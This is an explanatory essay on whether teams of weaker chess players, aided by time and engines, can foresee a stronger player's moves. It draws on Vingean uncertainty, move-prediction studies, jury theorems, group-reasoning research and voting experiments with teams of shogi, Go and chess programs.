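# Can a team of weaker chess players, given time and computers, anticipate a stronger player?

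## What it means to anticipate a stronger player

In chess both players see the whole board and chance plays no part, so when one player keeps beating another, the difference must lie in the moves they choose. Some of the stronger player's moves will be ones the weaker player didn't expect. Weaker players have tried to make up the difference by working together, taking a long time over each move and consulting computers. In 1999 a public "World Team" did all three against Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player. Foreseeing a stronger player's moves is different from getting a good result against that player, and there is a short argument that foreseeing all of them is impossible.

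A weaker player cannot predict every move a stronger player would make. If they could, they could play those moves themselves and be just as strong. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, whose main contributor was the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, applies this argument to Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Kasparov in a 1997 match. To build a machine that played better than they did, its programmers had to give up the ability to intuit its moves. The term comes from the novelist Vernor Vinge, who once tried to write a story about a human with artificially raised intelligence. His editor rejected it because, he said, nobody could write such a story.

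Yampolskiy (2019) presents the same idea as a formal impossibility result: nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans. Copying a player's strength requires predicting every move, because someone who predicts four in five may still lose badly on the fifth. The result rules out only perfect foresight, so imperfect prediction may still be possible.

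It also depends on what "weaker" means. A team with two days to think is stronger than its members are at the board. If such a team predicted every move of a grandmaster, that would show only that the team, given two days, was at least as strong as the grandmaster, which is no contradiction. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* accordingly limits its claim to prediction "without machine aid". A reader comments there that a person with enough paper could work through Deep Blue's computations by hand and get its exact move, but concedes that this would take an unfeasible amount of time. So foresight is limited by time and tools, and how far a real team can extend it is a question for experiment.

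### Sure of the result, unsure of the moves

An observer can be confident that a player will win while having little idea how. In *Belief in Intelligence*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster, "Mr. G". An amateur asked to guess either man's next move can only look for the best move, and so makes the same guess for both. The belief that Kasparov is better instead affects the amateur's forecast of who will win. Yudkowsky compares this to being driven to the airport through an unfamiliar city. The passenger can predict the arrival without being able to predict a single turn, because the driver wants to get there and knows the way.

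Arbital illustrates this with a thought experiment in which a forecaster assigns a probability, at every turn, to each move Deep Blue might make. A second player, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those probabilities. The forecaster has the same expectations about either player's next move, but expects to lose to Deep Blue and hopes to beat RandomBlue.

This is because the forecaster cannot tell which unlikely moves are good. Suppose the forecaster gives bad-looking moves a total probability of 2 per cent at each turn. If the forecast is well calibrated, Deep Blue plays a bad-looking move about once in fifty turns, but it does so when the move is better than it looks. RandomBlue plays such moves just as often, whether or not they are good. Over 40 turns, the chance that it plays at least one is 1 − 0.98^40, or about 55 per cent, and one may be enough to lose to a competent opponent.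 The forecaster should therefore expect to do worse after an unexpected move by Deep Blue, but better after one by RandomBlue.

### Four things a team might achieve

"Anticipating" a player can mean several things, and a team may manage one of them without the others.

The strictest test of anticipation is naming the next move. The match rate is the share of positions in which a predictor's first choice is the move the other player makes. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) measured it on online games, with about 500,000 positions for each of nine levels of human skill. It left out opening moves, which many players know by heart, and moves made when short of time. Stronger settings of Stockfish, a leading chess program, predicted humans of almost every level better than weaker settings did. But Maia, a program trained on human games for the paper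 and run without look-ahead, predicted people far better than Stockfish. So skill at chess helps in predicting moves, but knowing the kind of player helps too. In *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity (Ep. 22)*, an interview for Conversations with Tyler, Kasparov said that a player may occasionally look for a move that is not objectively best, and recalled that he knew almost all his opponents and what to expect from them.

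Coverage is a looser standard that measures the share of positions in which the predictor had listed and analysed the move played. This is arguably more useful for a team preparing its replies, since the team is ready even if the move was third on its list. *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) uses a similar measure, checking whether a program's move is among Stockfish's top one, three, five or ten. Coverage is hard to interpret without the length of the list. A typical position has around 30 legal moves, so five picked at random would include the move played about one time in six, and a team could score 100 per cent without any foresight by listing every legal move.

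A team might also foresee the opponent's plan, such as an attack on the king's side, without knowing which piece will move first. This is what many players would mean by understanding an opponent, and it is the hardest of the four to measure. In *What Counts as Strategic Reasoning*, Ciancarini and Pareschi (2026) sorted 84 groups of recent chess studies by what they examined; 63 covered choosing a move, and only 17 covered longer-range planning. They warn that a strong move does not prove there was a plan behind it. Similarly, a team can guess a move correctly without seeing its purpose.

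Finally, a team might have a sound reply to whatever the stronger player does, without needing to predict it. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay gives the example of a thermostat, which holds a room at 20°C without predicting the weather. Among games, the clearest example is noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe). Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* notes that even a perfect player can only draw against a human who knows the game, so the human can avoid losing even if they guess every move wrong.

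### The playing gap, and why a good score is weak evidence

The playing gap, unlike foresight, has an agreed unit. Each player's results produce an Elo rating, and if one player's rating is D points higher than another's, that player's expected score per game is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

where a win counts 1, a draw ½ and a loss 0.

| Rating gap (D) | Stronger player's expected score | Weaker player's expected score | Most draws possible if the weaker player never wins |
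|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.36 | 72% |
| 200 | 0.76 | 0.24 | 48% |
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 18% |

The last column is included because an expected score differs from the chance of winning. A player rated 200 points below an opponent could lose 52 of 100 games, draw the other 48, and still be performing exactly as the ratings predict. One draw is therefore weak evidence that a team has closed the gap in strength.

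A good score against a stronger player is weaker evidence of foresight than correct predictions of that player's moves. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (Anderson, Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2016) defines a blunder as a move that worsens the result a player could get with best play from both sides. A defender in a drawn position only has to avoid blunders, and chooses each reply after seeing the opponent's move. In principle, a team could therefore hold a draw with a match rate of zero, having predicted none of its opponent's moves. A team can also foresee a crushing move and still lose because it has no defence. A good score is still some evidence of foresight, since a sound move must stand up to every answer, and a long run of sound moves suggests that somebody looked at the dangerous ones. But the score doesn't show which moves the team expected.

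A player's rating also depends on the pool of opponents. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports that one program on the website Lichess was rated 2895 against humans and 2299 against other programs.

### Where the gap lies

Most moves in a game do little to separate strong players from weak ones. A player who loses a piece usually has to recapture, perhaps with only one way to do it, and a king in check may have only one square to go to. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes ALLIE, a program that imitates human players. It correctly predicted 56 per cent of their moves overall, but 74 per cent of castling moves and 87 per cent of pawn promotions. Guessing at random among 30 moves would get about 3 per cent. ALLIE's accuracy rose as games went on, whereas *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025), using another method,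 found that accuracy was lowest around move 25, in the middle game, where players have the most freedom. *Maia-2* (2024) reports that good moves are easier to predict than bad ones because errors vary more, which is mildly encouraging for anyone trying to predict a strong player.

A player can often choose the same moves as a stronger player and still be much weaker. Ruoss and colleagues trained neural networks to reproduce Stockfish's judgements without searching through future moves. Three small networks, trained on the same number of games but to predict different things, chose Stockfish's move in 63.0, 58.5 and 56.7 per cent of test positions. When networks of these three types played one another, the type with the highest match rate finished 492 Elo points above the type with the lowest. The Elo formula converts that gap to an expected score of 94 per cent, although the two types' match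 rates differed by only about six percentage points. A much larger network, trained on ten times as many games, was still some 400 points weaker than the Stockfish it was imitating.

Anderson and colleagues give a reason to expect this. They studied endgames with at most six pieces on the board, for which a tablebase (a computed file of perfect play) shows exactly which moves are blunders. They measured a position's danger by the share of legal moves that are blunders. Among online players rated 1200 to 1800, in games of three minutes a side, increasing that share by 0.2 raised the error rate by more than an extra 600 rating points lowered it. Greater skill cut errors by roughly the same proportion at every level of danger, so most of its benefit comes in dangerous positions. For example, halving the error rate would take it from 2 to 1 per cent in a safe position and from 30 to 15 per cent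 in a dangerous one. Fast endgames are a narrow sample, so the exact figures should not be applied to slow middle games. A position with only one good move can also be easy if that move is an obvious recapture, but players went wrong more often when there were more wrong moves to choose from.

The share of moves a team predicts correctly overstates how well it anticipates a stronger player. A team that names 60 per cent of a grandmaster's moves may have named only those that any club player would have played. A better measure is how often the team predicts the moves a club player would not have played.

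### Engines, centaurs and what counts as help

An engine is a program that evaluates chess positions and chooses moves. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) distinguishes engines such as Deep Blue and Stockfish, which search through a tree of possible moves and replies, from AlphaZero and Leela Chess Zero, which use a neural network to guide the search, and from networks like those of Ruoss and colleagues, which do not search. On one computer rating list, Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444 in April 2026. Magnus Carlsen, the top human, was rated 2839 in September 2025. Because the engines and Carlsen were rated in different pools of players, the difference between their ratings is only a rough measure of the gap, but the engines are undoubtedly stronger. An engine's strength also depends on its settings. *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent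 teammate* (2026) points out that users can limit Stockfish to a chosen rating, so the name "Stockfish" can refer to opponents of different strengths.

A centaur is a human or human team that chooses moves with the help of engines. In 1998 Kasparov introduced advanced chess, in which each player may consult an engine during the game. Later freestyle contests admitted any mix of people and engines. Ciancarini and Pareschi describe the original idea as a division of labour in which the engine calculates tactics and the human supplies judgement and longer plans. They add that this might not last, because once the engine is much the better player, the human is more likely to spoil its move than improve it, although choosing and tuning the engines may still be useful.

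To say that the engine "helped" is therefore ambiguous. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, call it augmentation when the pair does better than the human alone, and synergy when the pair does better than both the human alone and the machine alone. Writing P for performance, H for the human and A for the machine, Ciancarini and Pareschi put it as

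augmentation = P(H+A) − P(H)

synergy = P(H+A) − max{P(H), P(A)}

If a player performs at 2400, an engine at 3000, and the two together at 2900, then augmentation (the team's gain over the player alone) is +500 and synergy (its gain over the better partner) is −100. The player would have done better still by copying the engine. This pattern is common outside chess. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled experiments in which people worked with generative AI. On average, the pairs beat unaided humans by 0.53 standard deviations. In the smaller set of experiments that also tested the AI alone, the pairs did worse than the better partner by 0.35 standard deviations. Whether a chess team needs augmentation or synergy depends on its opponent. Against a grandmaster, a team with a modern engine needs only augmentation, which it could get by playing whatever the engine suggests.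 If the opponent is stronger than the team's best engine, the team needs synergy, so it has to add something the engine lacks.

A weaker side can get help from more people, more time or computers. More people may suggest moves that no single member would have considered. More time lets the same people follow each line further. Computers can do both, and when the computer is stronger than the opponent, a good prediction may come entirely from the computer. Real contests tend to combine all three, so a good result seldom shows which one produced it.

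## What more heads and more time can add in theory

In theory, though not in a real contest, one can look at extra people and extra time separately. Extra people can help by voting, so that a majority overrules the mistakes of a few, or by pooling their ideas.

### Voting

The best-known result about voting, published by the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet in 1785, concerns a choice between two options, one of which is correct. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the theorem assumes that all voters have the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that the voters are independent, so whether one is right does not affect the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, a majority becomes more reliable as the (odd) number of voters grows, and its chance of being right approaches certainty.

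Suppose five voters each pick the better of two moves 60 per cent of the time. The majority is right if at least three of them are, which has probability

10 × 0.6^3 × 0.4^2 + 5 × 0.6^4 × 0.4 + 0.6^5 ≈ 0.68

where the 10 and the 5 count the possible groups of three and of four correct voters. Voting has raised 60 per cent to 68. If each voter is right only 40 per cent of the time, the same sum gives 32 per cent, and the team would do better to pick one member at random and follow that person.

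The theorem applies whether the "right" option is the team's best move or the move its opponent is about to make, since it requires only that the vote doesn't affect which option is right.

With about thirty legal moves to choose from instead of two options, few voters will be right more than half the time. List and Goodin (2001) showed in *Epistemic Democracy* that a large enough group is still likely to choose correctly under plurality voting, where the option with the most votes wins, if each voter is more likely to choose the correct option than any particular wrong one. In one of their examples there are five options, and each voter picks the correct one 30 per cent of the time and no wrong one more than 20 per cent of the time. The correct option wins outright 36 per cent of the time with 11 voters, 81 per cent with 101 and 98 per cent with 301.

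The result of a vote depends a lot on where the wrong votes go. Suppose five voters each choose among thirty moves and pick the best one 30 per cent of the time. If their other votes are spread evenly over the remaining 29 moves, the best move wins outright about 44 per cent of the time. If instead each voter picks the same tempting mistake 40 per cent of the time, the best move wins about 28 per cent of the time and the mistake about 48 per cent. Adding voters would then make the result worse, because a large crowd would almost always choose the mistake.

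Independence is also hard to achieve in chess, even with a secret ballot. Players who never speak to each other may have studied the same openings and read the same analysis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such shared influences tend to make people right or wrong together. The position is another shared influence, since Anderson and colleagues found that in endgames its difficulty predicts blunders better than the player's skill or remaining time does.

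Suppose that, in the earlier example of a choice between two moves, one position in five contains a trap. Each voter is right only 20 per cent of the time in those positions and 70 per cent of the time in the rest. The average is still 60 per cent, and a vote among five is still right in about 68 per cent of positions. But a very large crowd would get nearly every ordinary position right and nearly every trap wrong, so it could never do better than 80 per cent. This is discouraging for a team facing a stronger player, who presumably wins many games in positions with traps.

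Adding weaker members can also make a team less accurate. If four players who are each right 55 per cent of the time join one who is right 80 per cent of the time, their majority vote is right only about 69 per cent of the time. The team would do better to let the strongest player decide.

### Coverage

A team that only wants to have the right move on its list doesn't need a majority. If each of five analysts independently lists the move 30 per cent of the time, all five miss it with probability 0.7^5, or about 17 per cent. At least one of them therefore lists it about 83 per cent of the time. For N analysts who each list it with probability p, the formula is

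coverage = 1 − (1 − p)^N

A tempting mistake does no damage here, provided the analysts who like it still leave the right move on their lists.

But shared blind spots reduce coverage. Suppose each analyst lists the right move 55 per cent of the time in half of all positions and 5 per cent of the time in the other half. The average is again 30 per cent, but five analysts now cover only about 60 per cent of the moves, because each one nearly always misses the hard ones. Forty-five independent analysts would be needed for a 90 per cent chance of listing a move that only one in twenty would think of. A large crowd of amateurs could therefore be useful for its ideas even if its votes were of little use. But their list would be long, and the team would still have to work out which moves deserved attention.

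### Recognising the right move

How well people recognise an answer they failed to find depends on the kind of problem. In *The more the merrier?*, Amir, Amir and colleagues (2018) gave 296 people online one of two puzzles, each set on a network of points. One asked for a closed route that visited every point once. The other asked for a move that guaranteed a win in Geography, a two-player game in which players take turns extending a path and whoever runs into a dead end loses. Both puzzles came in easy and hard versions, and fewer than a fifth of participants solved either hard one. Everyone then judged three proposed solutions: a correct one, a wrong one and their own.

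| Participants who had failed to solve the hard puzzle | Route | Geography |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted the correct solution | 88% | 36% |
| Rejected the wrong solution | 94% | 45% |

Chess is much more like Geography than like finding a route. To check a move in either game, a player has to consider each reply the opponent could make, then the answers to those replies, and so on, whereas anyone can check a route by following it once.

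Amir and colleagues used these figures to simulate groups that decide by majority. On the route puzzle, larger groups always did better. On Geography, groups of 12 did best and larger ones did worse, even though the chance that somebody had found the answer kept rising. In their simplified model, extra members help only if the average member judges proposals correctly more than half the time. They suggest having a large group propose solutions and a group of experts choose among them.

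The people in that experiment never spoke to one another, whereas a chess team can argue about a move. Psychologists have studied what discussion adds since at least the 1970s, and some of them are pessimistic. *Process loss* was Ivan Steiner's name, in 1972, for what a group wastes through the way it works together. *The case of process loss in a variety of tasks* gives his account as an equation:

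actual productivity = potential productivity − process loss

In a chess team, process loss might include analysts duplicating each other's work or missing a good line because it appears late in a long discussion.

Patrick Laughlin, another psychologist, found that whether a group avoids this loss depends largely on whether a member with the right answer can demonstrate it to the others. When one can, "truth wins", meaning that a single correct member is enough. *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups* (Trouche, Sander and Mercier, 2014) cites the Wason selection task, a well-known logic puzzle that 10 to 20 per cent of people solve alone and 70 to 80 per cent solved after discussing it in small groups. In the paper's first experiment, 42 students answered short, misleading arithmetic problems and then read another participant's argument. Students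 with a wrong answer who read an argument for the right one switched to it 45 per cent of the time, and no student with the right answer switched to a wrong one.

*Group Problem Solving*, a set of University of Oregon teaching notes, is less encouraging. It gives the usual rule as "truth-supported wins", under which a group accepts a correct answer if at least two members arrive at it, though one is enough on insight problems. In the team of five analysts, at least one lists the right move 83 per cent of the time, but at least two do so only 47 per cent. If the team needs two supporters to adopt a move, its process loss is 36 percentage points.

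Confidence can also keep a group from reaching the right answer. Trouche and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which pairs of people solved easy mathematical problems. All 24 pairs whose more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 pairs whose more confident partner was wrong. In another study, the only person with the right answer sometimes didn't share it because they weren't sure of it. Even when an answer can be proved logically, a group may not adopt it. *Belief Bias in Individual and Collective Reasoning* reports that groups did only modestly better than individuals at judging syllogisms, which have definite answers.

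### How far analysis can demonstrate a chess move

Some chess moves are easy to verify. Suppose an analyst claims that a series of checks forces mate, and that the opponent has two legal replies at each of three turns. The team has at most 2^3 = 8 lines to go through, and anyone who knows the rules can confirm the result. But if the opponent has thirty replies at each turn, there are 30^3 = 27,000 lines, even when the analyst needs only one answer to each reply. Most of those replies will be pointless, but it takes skill to decide which ones to ignore.

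In a quiet position, the analysis may not end in anything as clear as mate. One team member may think a weak pawn will matter in thirty moves while another disagrees, and neither can calculate that far. Anderson and colleagues note that for most positions, neither people nor engines can work out the result of best play. An engine may also prefer one move to another when both lead to the same result. The team could therefore have no way to settle the argument, even if everyone agreed that the position has a true value.

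Bad moves are often easier to expose than good ones are to prove, since one strong reply may be enough to refute a bad move. Groups seem suited to exposing errors. *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991) compared four-person groups with four people working separately on problems that required inferring a rule. The groups did only as well as the second-best individual at finding correct rules, but they matched the best individual at rejecting implausible ones. If this carries over to chess, a team should be better at avoiding blunders than at finding the best move.

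Demonstration also helps a team less when it is trying to predict its opponent. Analysis might prove that two moves both win, but it can't show which one the opponent will prefer.

### Why extra hours differ from extra people

Five people working for two hours can't always do what one person could do in ten. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) compare easy and hard Sudoku puzzles. Several people could fill in different squares of an easy puzzle at the same time. In a hard one, each square depends on others, so a long chain of deductions has to be made in order, and extra people can do little to help.

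They formally define a problem of size N as parallel if a circuit of simple logic gates can solve it with a width (roughly, the amount of work done at once) that grows no faster than a power of N, and a depth (the number of steps in sequence) that grows no faster than a power of log N. They call any other problem inherently serial. Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows the practical effect. If a fifth of a job has to be done in sequence, five workers can finish it at most 2.8 times as fast as one, and a thousand workers still can't finish it five times as fast.

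Chess analysis is a mixture of both. A team can give each member a different candidate move and let them all start at once. But suppose one of them finds, after an hour, that a promising attack fails because the enemy king escapes through a particular square. This suggests covering that square first and attacking afterwards. Nobody could have started with that idea, because nobody knew the square mattered. The improved attack may have its own flaw, which takes another round to find and another to repair. A team with two days for each move can go through many such rounds, while a team with ten minutes may not finish one, however many members it has.

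One analyst with five hours can examine five candidate moves in turn, so extra time can partly substitute for extra people. It is less useful for finding new ideas, since a person who overlooks a type of move in the first hour may well still overlook it in the fifth.

This argument has limits, some of which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their claims concern problems in general, and many particular cases of a serial problem may have parallel shortcuts. Chess players often need only an approximate answer, which may also take fewer sequential steps. For the very hardest problems, such as perfect chess on ever larger boards, the total amount of computation matters more than its order. The theory explains why hours and people aren't interchangeable, but it doesn't let us calculate how many rating points an extra hour adds.

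### Two predictions

If this is right, then as a team gains members, its list of candidate moves should improve faster than its choices from that list. When a stronger player surprises the team, the move should often be one that somebody had listed but the rest had passed over. If nobody had listed most of the surprising moves, that would count against the prediction and suggest that the members shared the same blind spots.

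Teams should also gain more in tactical positions, where calculation can settle a disagreement, than in positions that depend on long-term judgement. But a team adds nothing when a tactic is so simple that every member finds it alone, so the gain should be largest for tactics that are hard to find but easy to check. Both predictions are based on puzzles, simulations and arithmetic, and only chess games can test them.

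## Experiments with teams of programs and small groups of people

Most of the controlled evidence on teams comes from programs, because experiments need about a thousand games and a program can play that many against the same opponent without getting better or worse. Over a thousand games, luck typically moves a score by up to 1.6 percentage points either way, so a team that scores 54 per cent against one of its own members is probably stronger than that member. The same score over fifty games would be very weak evidence. The experiments use chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess).

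### Copies of one program

A team of identical programs would agree on every move, so a vote would change nothing. Obata, Sugiyama and colleagues (2011), in *Consultation Algorithm for Computer Shogi*, got round this by making several different players out of one program. A shogi program looks some moves ahead, gives a number to each position it reaches, and plays the move that leads to the best number it can force. The researchers added random amounts to those numbers, different ones for each copy, so that the copies sometimes disagreed. The team then chose its moves by majority voting:

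1. Each copy searches the position and names its best move.
2. The team plays the move with the most votes.
3. If two or more moves tie, the team picks one of them at random.

Sato (2013), in *An Analysis of Voting Algorithm in Games*, describes a variant in which a leader's vote counts 1.5 and everyone else's counts 1. The leader's move wins if all the members disagree, but any two other members who agree can outvote the leader.

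The same group of shogi researchers also tried a rule with no voting in it. Sugiyama, Obata and colleagues (2011), in *Optimistic Selection Rule Better Than Majority Voting System*, had the team proceed like this:

1. Each copy searches the position and reports its best move, along with the number its search gives that move.
2. The team plays the move with the highest number.

A single copy with the highest evaluation can therefore overrule fifteen others. This optimistic rule did better than majority voting, even though the highest evaluation might simply be the one with the largest random error. Teams of 16 or more copies raised the winning rate of the strongest shogi programs from 50 per cent to 60 or higher. A winning rate of 60 per cent corresponds to an advantage of about 70 Elo points.

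Although the random amounts made every copy weaker than the original program, as Sato points out, the copies played better than the original when they chose moves by majority vote. So a team of weaker players can outplay a stronger one, at least when its members are slightly weakened versions of the stronger player. Sato suggests that the random amounts may seldom change the program's choice when it is a good move but often change it when it is a bad one, so bad moves lose more votes than good moves do. Sato also proves that, to beat the original, the vote must improve the original's moves by more, on average, than it worsens them, but this condition nearly restates the result.

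### Voting with no knowledge at all

Obata, Hoki and Ito (2010) tested an extreme version of this idea in *A discussion on efficiency of consultation method with pseudo-random number*. They removed everything that Bonanza, a leading shogi program, used to judge positions, even the values of the pieces, and had it give each position a random number instead. Teams of these programs played against a single one, with 1,000 games for each team size and about a second per move.

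| Copies in the team | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games won with majority voting | not tested | 56.5% | 67.9% | 71.2% |
| Games won with the optimistic rule | 54.1% | 62.4% | 63.6% | 68.9% |

A vote among players with no knowledge can help because their moves are not entirely random. The highest of thirty random numbers is usually higher than the highest of five, so a program that looks ahead and compares random numbers tends to choose moves that leave it many options and its opponent few. In shogi, having more options is generally an advantage. The programs even tended to capture pieces and give check, although they were not programmed to value either.

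A single copy shows this preference only weakly. From the starting position, the most popular move was a pawn advance that opens a line for the bishop, which a single copy chose only 12.6 per cent of the time. The researchers calculated that a vote among 16 copies would choose this move 30 per cent of the time, and a vote among 256 copies would choose it 88 per cent of the time. The second most popular move, which a single copy chose 8.6 per cent of the time, would win a vote among 256 copies only 7 per cent of the time. This is an example of List and Goodin's plurality result, with a lead of only four percentage points in a single copy.

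Obata and colleagues noted that their earlier teams, whose members had kept their ordinary judgement, had won less than 60 per cent of games. They concluded that voting helps a team less when its members' own judgement is better.

The gains in chess are of a similar size. Sone, Nagatsuka and colleagues (2014), in *Investigation of the dispersion patterns of the voting results*, played 1,000-game matches between teams of different sizes, using copies of Stockfish and, separately, copies of another engine called Gull. These are the teams' scores against a single copy:

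| Copies in the team | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish | 54.1% | 56.9% | 57.5% | 57.2% | 58.4% |
| Gull | 54.7% | 56.9% | 58.7% | 58.0% | 59.6% |

A team of seven copies of a program gained roughly 60 or 65 rating points over a single copy. Most of that gain came with the first four copies, and matches between teams of seven and teams of six were nearly even. One reason is that the copies often agreed. Three copies of Stockfish chose the same move in 57 per cent of positions and split two to one in another 34 per cent, so a vote could make a difference in few positions.

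### Different programs

If copies of one program agree too much, a team of different programs might do better. Obata and colleagues had three well-known shogi programs, YSS, GPS and Bonanza, choose moves together, and found that the team played better than any of them alone. In 2010 a program called Akara, which used the same approach, beat one of Japan's top women professionals.

An obvious objection to including weaker members is that a team could use several copies of its best member instead. *Multi-agent Team Formation* (Marcolino, Jiang and Tambe, 2013) tested this in Go on a small 9×9 board. One team consisted of Fuego, then among the strongest Go programs, and three weaker programs, GnuGo, Pachi and MoGo. A six-member version added two weakened variants of Fuego. The rival teams consisted entirely of copies of Fuego, which didn't always choose the same move because their search was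 partly random. Each team played 1,000 games against a single Fuego and chose every move by a vote. One version of the voting rule broke ties at random, and another used the strongest member's choice.

The mixed team increased the winning rate against Fuego by 17 per cent and did 7 per cent better than the team of copies. It also did 7 to 9 per cent better than a version of Fuego that spread a single search over several processors. That comparison matters because a team of six does more computing than one program and might have won for that reason alone. The advantage over the copies was statistically significant with six members when Fuego could use its library of stored opening moves, but not when the researchers removed the library.

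How can weaker members improve a team? Marcolino and colleagues give an example with five players and four positions.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | right | wrong | right | right |
| Player 2 | wrong | right | right | wrong |
| Player 3 | right | right | wrong | wrong |
| Player 4 | right | right | wrong | right |
| Player 5 | wrong | wrong | right | right |

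No player is right in more than three positions, and three players are right in only two. But in every position three of the five are right, so the majority is always right. A team made up only of copies of Player 1 would get Position 2 wrong, however many copies it had. The earlier case, in which adding four weak voters to a strong one made the results worse, was different because the weak voters were no better in the positions where the strong one failed.

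Marcolino and colleagues prove that a mixed team can beat copies of the best player only if some other member does better than that player in at least one kind of position. They then checked whether their programs met this condition. To estimate the best move in each of 100 positions, they let Fuego think for fifty times its usual limit. Each program then played every position 50 times. The weaker programs found the best move more often than Fuego in 17 to 26 per cent of positions, although the difference was statistically clear in only 6 to 12 per cent. Fuego itself supplied the "best" moves, so the test probably favoured it, and the true figures could be higher.

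Knowing who is good at what would help a team even more. In a simulation of 1,200 random four-member teams, the average team scored 0.56 when it broke ties at random, on a scale where 1 is about the best possible. It scored 0.61 when ties went to the member who was strongest overall, and 0.74 when they went to the member who was strongest in that particular position. A real team seldom knows which member is strongest in a particular position, and the Go team didn't.

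### A poll of amateurs inside a neural network

All these voters were programs written to play well. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) came closer to polling weak human players. They trained neural networks to continue the written records of games from the website Lichess, without supplying the rules or the board positions. Three networks were trained only on games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500 respectively.

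A network like this assigns a probability to each possible move. A setting called temperature determines how it chooses among them. At 1, it picks moves in proportion to their probabilities, and near 0, it almost always plays the most likely one.

Suppose the network has learned from ten players. In some position, four would play a good move and the other six would each make a different mistake. If the network imitates the group perfectly, it gives the good move a probability of 40 per cent and each mistake 10 per cent. At a temperature of 1 it plays like a member picked at random, and Zhang and colleagues prove that under their assumptions such a player cannot do better than the best member. At a temperature near 0 it plays the good move every time, as the group would if it voted.

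They measured each network's strength over 300 games against three levels of Stockfish, using a rating system similar to Elo. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. The 1000 network was nearer 1450, about 450 points above the best player it had learned from. By the Elo formula, that gap would give it an expected score of 93 per cent against that player. The networks surpassed the players they had learned from only at low temperatures, as the voting explanation predicts.

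The improvement came from a minority of moves. Lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning, by Stockfish's estimate, by about 2 percentage points per move on average, but by more than 5 points in some positions. Weak players often play sensibly until they blunder, and a vote can remove the blunders.

In 100 games by the network trained on the weakest players, the researchers also checked how often its move was the one Stockfish ranked first after a one-second search. The match rate was 22.6 per cent at a temperature of 1 and 29.6 per cent at 0.001. The share of its moves that were among Stockfish's top five rose from 56 to 67 per cent. So the poll of amateurs was better than a typical amateur at naming a much stronger player's first choice, but it still missed seven times in ten, and its foresight improved far less than its playing strength.

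The network trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't show this effect and didn't get past 1500 at any temperature. Zhang and colleagues suspect that its players were too alike. In positions that came up more than 100 times in their data, moves varied most among players rated up to 1000 and least in the group that went up to 1500. They suggest that a player rated 1000 may be roughly a 1500 player who makes extra random mistakes, but that random mistakes don't explain the difference between 1500 and 2000 players. Players at 1500 may make more of the same mistakes as each other. This explanation is a guess based on three networks, but it fits the shogi result that voting helps weak members most.

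The poll was also imaginary, because most positions after about the sixteenth move occurred only once in the data, so the network had to infer what everyone else would have played. According to the paper, the method removes errors but gives no evidence of ideas that none of the players could have had.

### Choosing between two advisers

When two players disagree, a vote can't settle it, so someone has to choose between their moves. Shoresh and Loewenstein (2025), in *Modeling the Centaur*, studied this choice using Maia, the program that imitates human players, and Leela, an engine that learned chess entirely by playing against itself. Their version of Maia played at a rating of about 1900, and they first paired it with a Leela network of nearly the same strength. Both programs picked moves without searching ahead. When they picked the same move, the team played it. Otherwise, a third program,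 the manager, chose between the two moves. The opponent was Stockfish, set to a very shallow search. Each team played 1,000 games, playing each of 500 openings once as White and once as Black.

| Player or team | Score against Stockfish | Gain over Maia alone, in Elo points |
|---|---|---|
| Leela alone | 0.352 | −35 |
| Maia alone | 0.400 | 0 |
| Team with a weak expert as manager | 0.478 | +55 |
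| Team with the best expert manager | 0.501 | +70 |
| Team with a trained manager | 0.544 | +100 |
| Team with an "oracle" as manager | 0.799 | +310 |

(The scores come from the paper; the gains follow from the Elo formula and are rounded to the nearest five points.)

Picking between the two moves at random gave a score between Maia's and Leela's, so having a choice of two moves didn't help by itself. The expert manager was another copy of Stockfish, which evaluated both moves and chose the one it rated higher. Letting it look further ahead made surprisingly little difference. An expert that would have scored 0.942 playing alone raised the team's score only to about 0.5.

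Shoresh and Loewenstein attribute this to the "curse of knowledge", the difficulty experts have in imagining what others don't know. The expert evaluates a move as though it will be playing the rest of the game. It might choose a sacrifice that wins with perfect follow-up, which Maia and Leela then have to find. Human teams could have the same problem if a grandmaster picks a move and leaves club players to carry it out.

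The trained manager started with no knowledge of chess. Its only input was the position, without the two proposed moves, and it chose whether to use Maia's move or Leela's. To train it, the researchers took positions where the two programs disagreed, played the game out once with each move, and used the results as feedback. The manager beat the best expert. When the researchers examined its network, they found that it was sensitive to pieces under attack, but found no sign that it was predicting what Maia or Leela would play. It seems to have learned which kinds of position suited each program, the knowledge that was so valuable in the Go simulation.

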